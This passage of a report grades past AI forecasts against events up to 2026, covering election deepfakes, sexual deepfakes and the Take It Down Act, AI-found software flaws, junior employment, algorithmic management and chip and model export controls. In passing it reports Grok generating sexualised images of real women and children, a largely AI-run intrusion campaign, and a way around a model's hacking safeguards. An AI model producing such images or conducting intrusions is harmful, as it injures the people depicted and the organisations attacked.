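In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the alarm over election deepfakes against all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They judged that the makers of 39 had not meant to deceive. These included parodies, wrong answers from chatbots, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Another four were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead voters.

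Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", misleading clips made with ordinary editing, were seven times as common as AI content in false claims about the US election. One clip slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so extra fakes reach partisans who already had plenty and change few minds.

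The study has limits. WIRED could list only what journalists had noticed, and fakes in private messaging groups are hard to see. The German Marshall Fund's list has 133 entries, though it started earlier. The cost estimate applies to one item at a time, while the fear in 2018 was of thousands of different messages for thousands of different people. Nobody measured whether any of the 78 changed a vote. Even so, 35 known attempts in a year with so many national elections is far fewer than the warnings implied.

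*Don't Panic Yet*, a longer review from the same institute, reached a similar conclusion. A Reuters Institute summary of it, *Generative AI and elections*, states that AI's influence on election outcomes "has been overestimated". It also argues that the alarm itself does damage, because it can draw attention away from other harms, lead to poor laws and lower people's trust in democracy.

### Did preparation prevent the harm?

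One defense of the warnings is that people acted on them. According to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, 20 US states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, and 15 of those laws dated from 2024. In February 2024, twenty technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive election content, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent.

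These measures probably deterred some people, but they seem too weak to explain the whole result. Most of the state laws only required labels, and a federal judge blocked one of California's. Fakes were also rarer than feared in India, Indonesia and Bangladesh, where American laws did not apply.

The 2026 midterms were a better test, because far more campaigns used AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, which implies about $60,000 then. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had a lower total in early October, partly because much of the money came later. Labelling rules had not done much, since more than 70% of AI campaign videos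 carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

The ads did not help the side that bought most of them. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. A lost election is weak evidence about whether ads work, since these may have gained a few votes in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere. But if undisclosed AI video could easily decide elections, the effect should have been visible in 2026. In October, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) still argued that the danger was growing.

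The more serious reply is that researchers have been counting deceptive fakes, and so miss the harm done by AI propaganda that doesn't deceive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) drew on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and influencers and political consultants in India. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits or ruin their reputation. They wanted to persuade people and had little need to deceive them. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoon avatars helped soften the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency.

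Experiments with chatbots suggest that persuasion is the better reason to worry. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one presidential candidate. The version that favoured Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies found for campaign advertisements. The effect is probably smaller in a real campaign, where most voters would avoid such a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which is evidence against the threat of personalised disinformation that Brundage and colleagues imagined. Training that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

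False information can also disrupt an election without deepfakes. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used networks of accounts and paid influencers. The case did not involve fabricated video. The World Economic Forum was therefore partly right about false information in general, but the narrower warning that AI fakes would swing the 2024 elections was false.

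### The harm in plain sight

Pornography was the most common use of deepfakes from the beginning. Brundage and colleagues described how Reddit users had begun in late 2017 to put other people's faces into adult videos, and how Reddit and several pornography sites had then cracked down. But they discussed this under political security, as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence.

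That was the wrong way to understand the harm, although the paper had the right example more than seven years before the federal law. The Reddit videos were labeled as fake, and a woman whose face appears in one suffers even if every viewer knows it isn't her. Better detection, which the paper recommended against political fakes, would not help her much.

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold software for detecting deepfakes, was the first good measurement of deepfakes online. It counted 14,678 deepfake videos, almost double the number seven months earlier, and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. On the pornography sites it studied, every subject was a woman. The four largest sites for such videos had more than 134 million views between them. It also described DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into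 a fake nude. The app's developer withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating.

Deeptrace had a commercial reason to make deepfakes look like a big problem, and it counted only the videos it could find, so its absolute numbers are uncertain. Its proportions are probably about right. It hoped to sell to companies and governments that feared fraud and disinformation, so it had little to gain from finding that nearly all deepfakes were something else.

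The annual reports covered very little of this. None of the 69 forecasts that the State of AI Report graded concerns sexual images. The 2021 AI100 panel treated deepfakes mainly as a disinformation tool. Forrester predicted in October 2019, the month Deeptrace's count came out, that deepfake fraud would cost businesses more than $250 million in 2020. The World Economic Forum mentioned "non-consensual deepfake pornography" in January 2024, in half a sentence of its chapter on false information. That same month, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, and users viewed one of them about 47 million times before the site removed it. The AI Index listed the episode among its notable incidents in April, after newspapers around the world had covered it.

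### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Girls at American schools did more than any report to bring about the federal Take It Down Act. In October 2023, boys in Texas and New Jersey used AI apps to make nude pictures of their classmates, and two 14-year-old victims campaigned for legislation. Congress passed the act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Websites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces this rule.

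The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other critics object to the 48-hour rule. The Act has no penalty for false requests, so a website may remove lawful material, such as news photographs or criticism of a politician, because removal is safer than checking the request. Supporters answer that a fake nude spreads through a school in hours, so a slower procedure would be useless.

The worst episode so far began in late December 2025, seven months after the Act, when users of X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or sexual poses and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily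 blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people.

The Take It Down Act was not much use against this. Websites did not have to comply with the 48-hour rule until 19 May 2026. The Act's definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fell outside it. Most importantly, the Act punishes the person who publishes an image and regulates the site that hosts it, but places no duty on the company that makes the tool, which in Grok's case also ran the site.

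The EU has targeted the tools. The original AI Act, like the first draft in 2021, only required people to disclose that a deepfake was artificial, which does not help the victim of a sexual image. After the Grok scandal, legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps to the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Unlike the American law, the ban applies to developers, although small developers outside Europe may ignore it.

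### More software flaws, the same share of attacks

Brundage and colleagues also imagined an epidemic of ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. In their scenario, large companies start using AI to find flaws in their own programs, and criminals adopt the same methods a year or two later. Tens of millions of people then pay €300 each. The worst-hit devices are old phones, laptops and household gadgets that no longer receive updates.

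Nothing of the kind had happened by 2023. In 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents to a survey at a security conference the year before had expected one within twelve months, which was years too early. The first large campaign that an AI model mostly ran by itself was the Chinese state-linked one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 organisations, but it also made things up, and only some of the intrusions succeeded. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report* found that criminals and state-backed groups now actively use general-purpose AI in their attacks.

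The first half of the 2018 story is now happening on a large scale. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. A recorded flaw is one that somebody has found and reported, usually so that the maker can fix it, so the increase mainly reflects people looking harder and finding more.

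The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, a total of 100,000 flaws includes 1,400 exploited ones, compared with under 700 in 2025, when the total was below 50,000. If VulnCheck counted the same way in both years, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. It may rise further, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw months after its discovery.

Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the software. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to help software companies find their own flaws first, but had worried about small firms, poorer governments and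 individuals who can't keep up with repairs. The criminal epidemic in their story has not happened so far.

### An emergency debate that never met

In October 2025 Benaich's team forecast that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would trigger "the first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security". The team later clarified that the forecast would come true only if a specific attack led the UN Security Council to meet urgently or NATO members to hold formal consultations about a threat to their security. A debate that was already scheduled would not count.

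A year later the State of AI Report graded the forecast a partial, because AI risks had "reached the UN Security Council on September 23". Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, briefed the Council that day. No attack had prompted the meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that it had a general theme, "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", and took place during the annual General Assembly gathering.

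The Council had also discussed AI before, first in July 2023 (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). It held an open debate on AI in September 2025, about two weeks before Benaich's team published the forecast (United Nations, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*). Another scheduled meeting therefore did not bring the forecast event any closer, and the forecast is a miss by the team's own test. Scoring it that way lowers the 2025 edition's half-credit rate from 45% to 40%.

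The forecast also assumed that governments would treat a serious AI attack as an emergency for an alliance. When Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025, members of Congress sent letters and agencies gave briefings. States have spied on one another's computers for decades without convening the Security Council, and they reacted similarly to espionage with AI.

The lead times in the table for sexual images run to the signing of the Take It Down Act in May 2025.

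| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (one-off) | Sexual deepfakes, February 2018, as a threat to trust in video | 7 years 3 months | Partly foresaw | General advice on misuse; none specific to sexual images |
| Deeptrace (one-off) | October 2019 | 5 years 7 months | Foresaw | None assessed |
| World Economic Forum: sexual images | January 2024, in passing | 1 year 4 months | Partly foresaw | None specific to sexual images |
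| World Economic Forum: elections | January 2024 | No reference event | Partly foresaw on false information; wrong on AI fakes | None assessed |
| AI Now | None among its recommendations of 2017 to 2019 | None | Silent | None made |
| State of AI Report: sexual images | None among its forecasts | None | Silent | None made |
| State of AI Report: election investigation and emergency debate | October 2023 and October 2025 | Neither event happened in time | Wrong | None made |
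| AI Index | April 2024, after wide news coverage | 1 year 1 month | Partly foresaw | None made |
| AI100 (2021 panel) | Deepfakes mainly as disinformation | None | Silent on sexual images | None made |
| Gartner | False content in general, October 2017 | None | Silent on sexual images; wrong on the scale of false information | None made |
| Forrester | Deepfake fraud, October 2019 | None | Silent on sexual images | None made |

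## Jobs, algorithmic management and employee protest

People who lose out to software at work usually know their employer is responsible, because it chose the software. Reports about work and AI mostly took one of two approaches. Gartner and the World Economic Forum, which write largely for executives, forecast how many jobs technology would remove and create. AI Now wrote about who would control the work that remained, through productivity targets, pay set by software and decisions that employees couldn't contest.

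### Forecasts of jobs lost and gained

Gartner's December 2017 press release, *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates*, forecast that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. Gartner expected two million net new jobs by 2025. The release gave no method, named no country, and referred readers to a report for clients.

Nobody can check these totals, because that would require knowing how many jobs there would have been in 2020 without AI. The pandemic removed more than 20 million jobs in the United States in April 2020 alone, so an effect of half a million would have been impossible to detect. The forecast would also fit almost any outcome for junior workers, because Gartner expected AI to eliminate millions of middle- and low-level positions and to create millions of new ones, some of them entry-level.

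The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) explains its method. The Forum asked human resources chiefs and chief executives at 313 large employers how they expected their workforces to change by 2022. These companies had more than 15 million workers, and their answers implied a loss of 0.98 million jobs and a gain of 1.74 million. The Forum then extrapolated to large firms worldwide and estimated that 75 million jobs would be displaced and 133 million created. Both estimates are about 76 times the sample's figures, so the Forum used the answers of 313 companies to represent more than a billion workers.

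The Forum's researchers cautioned that small firms might differ, described their result as one of a range of estimates, and wrote that 75 million jobs "may be displaced". The World Economic Forum's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), left out most of these caveats and announced 58 million net new jobs. The totals covered many technologies besides AI, and no statistical agency counts displaced jobs by cause, so they can't be checked.

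Some of the details can be checked. In 2018, employers estimated that machines did 29% of the work, measured in hours, and expected about 42% by 2022. When the Forum asked again for its 2023 edition, employers put the share at 34%. They had overestimated how quickly they would automate, which gives reason to doubt the job totals built on the same survey. The Forum also listed software developers among the growing roles, and that held until about the end of the forecast period. Customer service workers appeared on both the growing and shrinking lists because employers in different industries disagreed.

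### The fall in junior employment

The reference event for this case is the first solid measurement of a fall in junior employment, published in August 2025. The November revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age and occupation using payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The data include at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The government's main household survey reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to show much about young software developers.

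The best-known figure from this research is the fall of nearly 20% in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives two starting points for that fall. The chapter highlights date it "from 2024", while the body of the same chapter measures it from the 2022 peak to September 2025. The second version is right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the fall from late 2022. The error makes the fall look much sharper, as if it had taken about a year instead of nearly three. The AI Index also isn't independent confirmation of the finding, because it repeats the payroll study, and Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow at the institute that publishes the Index.

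A year after the first version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen about 11% since November 2022, and in the other three it had grown about 10%. The shortfall is the gap between the actual level and the level if both had grown at the same rate:

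shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%. Young workers fell behind mainly because companies hired fewer of them, while dismissals and resignations among them became less common. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was much less visible where they use it as a collaborator.

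No annual report in this comparison had warned specifically about junior office workers. Anthropic executive Dario Amodei gave the clearest warning in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That was three months before the first measurement, and it is too early to judge the forecast. The AI Now Institute had expected AI to displace lower-wage earners disproportionately, a group that includes customer service agents but not software developers. The early productivity studies offered little warning because several found that the least experienced workers gained most from AI, but making beginners more productive can still lead an employer to hire fewer of them.

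### How much of it is due to AI

Payroll records show that young people in AI-exposed occupations fell behind, but not why. Companies, especially in technology, had hired heavily after the pandemic, US interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and remote work made it easier to move jobs abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjusted for interest rates and remote work.

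Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Without adjustments, employment of the youngest workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed group. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect on employment.

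The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that interest rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring poorly. But their research group's monthly tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, notes that with the fullest adjustments the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably drove the earlier declines. The 20% fall is correctly measured from 2022, but part of it probably has little to do with AI.

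Other data sources give mixed results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a US study that found advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had declined roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and a Danish study that concluded AI was not the main cause of falling early-career employment. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in the US household survey, although their absolute number barely changed. Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes a pattern in France closer to the American payroll data. Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

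U.S. studies from autumn 2026 disagree as well. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, a September analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concluded that generative AI had reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. In November, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, and no significant rise even after counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

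These results can all be true. Kaymak compared occupations, while Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. If a graduate can't get a programming job and takes a hospital job instead, junior employment in software falls but unemployment doesn't rise. AI probably explains part of the 19% shortfall, and the evidence for this has strengthened since 2024, but nobody has yet shown how large that part is.

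### Targets and pay set by software

In its 2018 report, the AI Now Institute discussed labour mostly in terms of hidden work, such as labelling training data, and called for more funding for labour organisers. The sixth recommendation of its 2019 report was much more specific. The institute named Amazon warehouses, Uber and Instacart, and linked productivity targets to chronic injuries, stress and even death. It also warned of "unpredictable algorithmic wage cuts", and called for workers to be able to contest such decisions and bargain collectively over standards.

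In a warehouse, a scanner records each item a worker handles. Software calculates the worker's rate and the time between scans, and flags people who are too slow. In April 2019, The Verge published documents showing that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year, and that the system could generate warnings automatically. Reporters had also found high injury rates at Amazon warehouses. These problems were already public by December 2019, and AI Now added that there would be a legal fight over workers' right to know and challenge their targets.

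California passed the first such law in September 2021. It requires warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and bars them from enforcing a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can also ask for their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed with similar laws. In 2024, California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers against their colleagues. The state's labour commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. None of these laws gives workers a say in how fast they must work, which was the larger part of AI Now's demand.

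The evidence on injuries supports AI Now's premise, though the cause is disputed. Amazon has reported higher injury rates than the rest of the US warehouse industry for years. In December 2024, a staff report from Bernie Sanders's Senate committee disclosed that Amazon's own researchers had linked speed to injuries and proposed relaxing discipline for slow work, but the company decided against it. Amazon answered that the internal study was flawed and that a later review had contradicted it. It also cited a 2024 ruling by a judge in Washington state that regulators had not proved the pace of work was hazardous. Gordon Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found about 40% fewer severe injuries in those with robots, but 77% more minor ones. They suggested that robots take over the heavy lifting while people repeat the same movements faster.

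Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with 258 British Uber drivers who had obtained their own data. Most earned less per hour after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023, which ended the fixed link between the fare and the driver's share. Uber disputed the findings. The drivers had volunteered, so they may not be typical, but few people outside Uber could have made the comparison without them.

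European drivers already had some right to contest software decisions under data protection law. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, finding that the company's human review had been little more than symbolic. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further, requiring companies that assign work through an app to tell workers how automated systems monitor and assess them. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and workers can demand a written explanation and a review. Companies may not process data on workers' emotional state. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, so there are no results yet. It covers drivers and couriers but not warehouse employees, whose injuries AI Now had put first.

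### Employees and military contracts

When AI Now called for protections for Google's employees, they had already won their best-known victory. In March 2018 the press reported that Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

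That December, Whittaker and colleagues recommended that technology companies protect conscientious objectors, organisers and ethical whistleblowers, and that employees have the right to know what they are working on and to refuse the work without retaliation. Whittaker worked at Google and had helped lead the protest against Maven. The 2018 report also warned that ethical codes have little effect without enforcement or accountability. A year later the AI Now Institute argued that pressure on companies and governments had come mainly from workers, community groups, journalists and researchers rather than from corporate ethics policies.

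The warning about company policy held up well. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and no outside body could hold it to them. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

Employees had less influence over their companies than it had seemed in 2018. Whittaker left Google in 2019 after accusing it of retaliating against her for organising a walkout over sexual harassment. Google denied retaliating. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted work. US labour law protects employees who organise over their pay and conditions, but much less clearly those who object to how a customer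 uses the product. The whistleblower rules in newer frontier-AI laws mainly cover catastrophic risk. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, but it reportedly signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days.

These defeats don't refute AI Now, which had asked for protection for protesters because companies could punish them. Maven was also an easier case than later ones, because the contract was small for Google and skilled AI researchers could easily find other jobs. Even so, the protest changed only Google's part in the work. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Palantir became the main one.

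The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the hardest case for AI Now's view, because the company's management refused the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, and on 26 February Amodei refused. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a measure meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

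The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, and argued that the law and elected officials, not a vendor, should set the limits on military operations. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

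Anthropic's limits were a stronger check than Google's principles, at least in the short run, because they restricted what a customer could do and management was willing to lose the customer. Employees played a supporting part, with hundreds at Google and OpenAI signing an open letter that backed the same limits. OpenAI nevertheless announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order, saying that it contained similar safeguards. As with Maven, the government could turn to another supplier when one refused. AI Now was right that a published principle is a weak check, but it underestimated what executives might do and overestimated how long employees would keep the power they had in 2018.

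The table measures forecasts about jobs against the first payroll study, from August 2025; forecasts about targets and pay against California's quota law of September 2021; and forecasts about company ethics policies against Google's change of principles in February 2025.

| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now: junior employment | None; a 2019 warning concerned lower-wage workers | None | Silent | None made |
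| AI Now: targets, pay and the right to contest | December 2019 | 1 year 9 months | Foresaw | Quota laws in five US states; EU rules for platform work due in national law by December 2026; no general right to bargain over targets |
| AI Now: employees, not company policy, as the check | December 2018 | 6 years 2 months | Partly foresaw: right about policies, too hopeful about employees | No general right to refuse military work; Google dismissed protesters in 2024 |
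| World Economic Forum | Global job totals, September 2018 | None | Silent on junior workers; totals can't be checked | None assessed |
| Gartner | Global job totals, December 2017 | None | Silent on junior workers; totals can't be checked | None assessed |
| State of AI Report | None among its forecasts | None | Silent | None made |
| AI Index | April 2026, after the payroll study | None | Silent | None made |
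| AI100 (2016 panel) | AI would replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term | None | Silent on junior workers | None assessed |
| Forrester | None among the predictions it has reviewed | None | Silent | None made |

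## Chips, cloud deals and training data

AI companies need advanced chips and huge amounts of computing power, text and images. Until about 2018 they mostly got these through ordinary contracts or by copying material online. Since then the US government has restricted the chips, competition authorities have examined the computing deals, and authors and artists have sued over the copying. Benaich's team made dated forecasts about all of these disputes, but forecast almost nothing about people harmed by police software or welfare algorithms.

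### The chip forecast that came true late

In June 2018 the State of AI Report forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become "an explicit part of the trade war between America and China". A year later it marked the forecast a miss, giving the explanation "Did not happen" on its scorecard.

That mark was arguably harsh even in 2019. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American suppliers from selling to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed memory chipmaker, without a licence. Jinhua was developing its chips with United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chipmaker, which suspended the work within days. US prosecutors then charged both companies with stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. A Chinese firm had lost access to a Taiwanese chipmaker because of American action, well within the forecast's year. The team gives partial marks when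 a forecast gets the event right but its size wrong, which would fit here.

The predicted event happened in full in May 2020, eleven months after the deadline. The Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei using American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped taking new orders from Huawei.

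The reference event for chips is 7 October 2022, when the department applied the same approach to China as a whole. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, or the machines for making advanced chips. The controls reached beyond American companies through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a chip made abroad as subject to US law if its maker used American technology. Nearly every advanced factory uses American technology, so the US government could decide what TSMC made for Chinese AI developers. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix had to get permission to keep bringing equipment into their factories in China. The 2018 forecast had named the right two countries four years and three months earlier.

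With a two-year deadline the forecast would have been a hit. The team's three other hardware misses also came true late, one of them more than four years after the forecast:

| Forecast | Deadline | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes part of the trade war | June 2019 | May 2020 for Huawei, October 2022 for China as a whole |
| A large company buys one of five named AI chip start-ups | October 2022 | July 2024, when SoftBank bought Graphcore |
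| A well-known chip start-up closes, or sells for under half its last valuation | October 2023 | July 2024, with the same sale |
| ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, is worth $500 billion | October 2022 | January 2026 |

The trade war forecast is the more impressive of these late successes, because it could easily have stayed false and readers could use it to decide which countries' companies to watch. Anyone who dismissed it after the 2019 mark would have been unprepared for the Huawei rule less than a year later. The forecast about ASML's share price is less impressive because anyone who expects demand for chips to keep growing will eventually be right about it.

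The one-year deadline that the State of AI Report defends is useful for comparing forecasters, but the team could easily keep the original grade and add a second one after, say, five years.

### Controls on the models themselves

The Biden administration tightened the chip controls in 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but Chinese developers are finding ways around them.

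In 2026 the US government extended its export controls from hardware to finished AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for specific exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

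The government had apparently learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that no model can yet resist every attempt to get around its safeguards, so the same standard would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, but it also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

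Mayer Brown notes that before this letter, the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its licence requirement covered foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued.

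On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and both models returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

On 16 October 2026 China published its own draft controls, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. They would apply to Chinese models deployed overseas if those models contain restricted technology. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and it lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of remote access that the American letter had blocked. AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry cited the danger of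 AI systems that write malicious software by themselves.

The strictest part of the draft is a narrower export ban. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical information infrastructure. The draft also covers design methods for AI chips with stacked components. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of publication, while the ministry prepares the final list.

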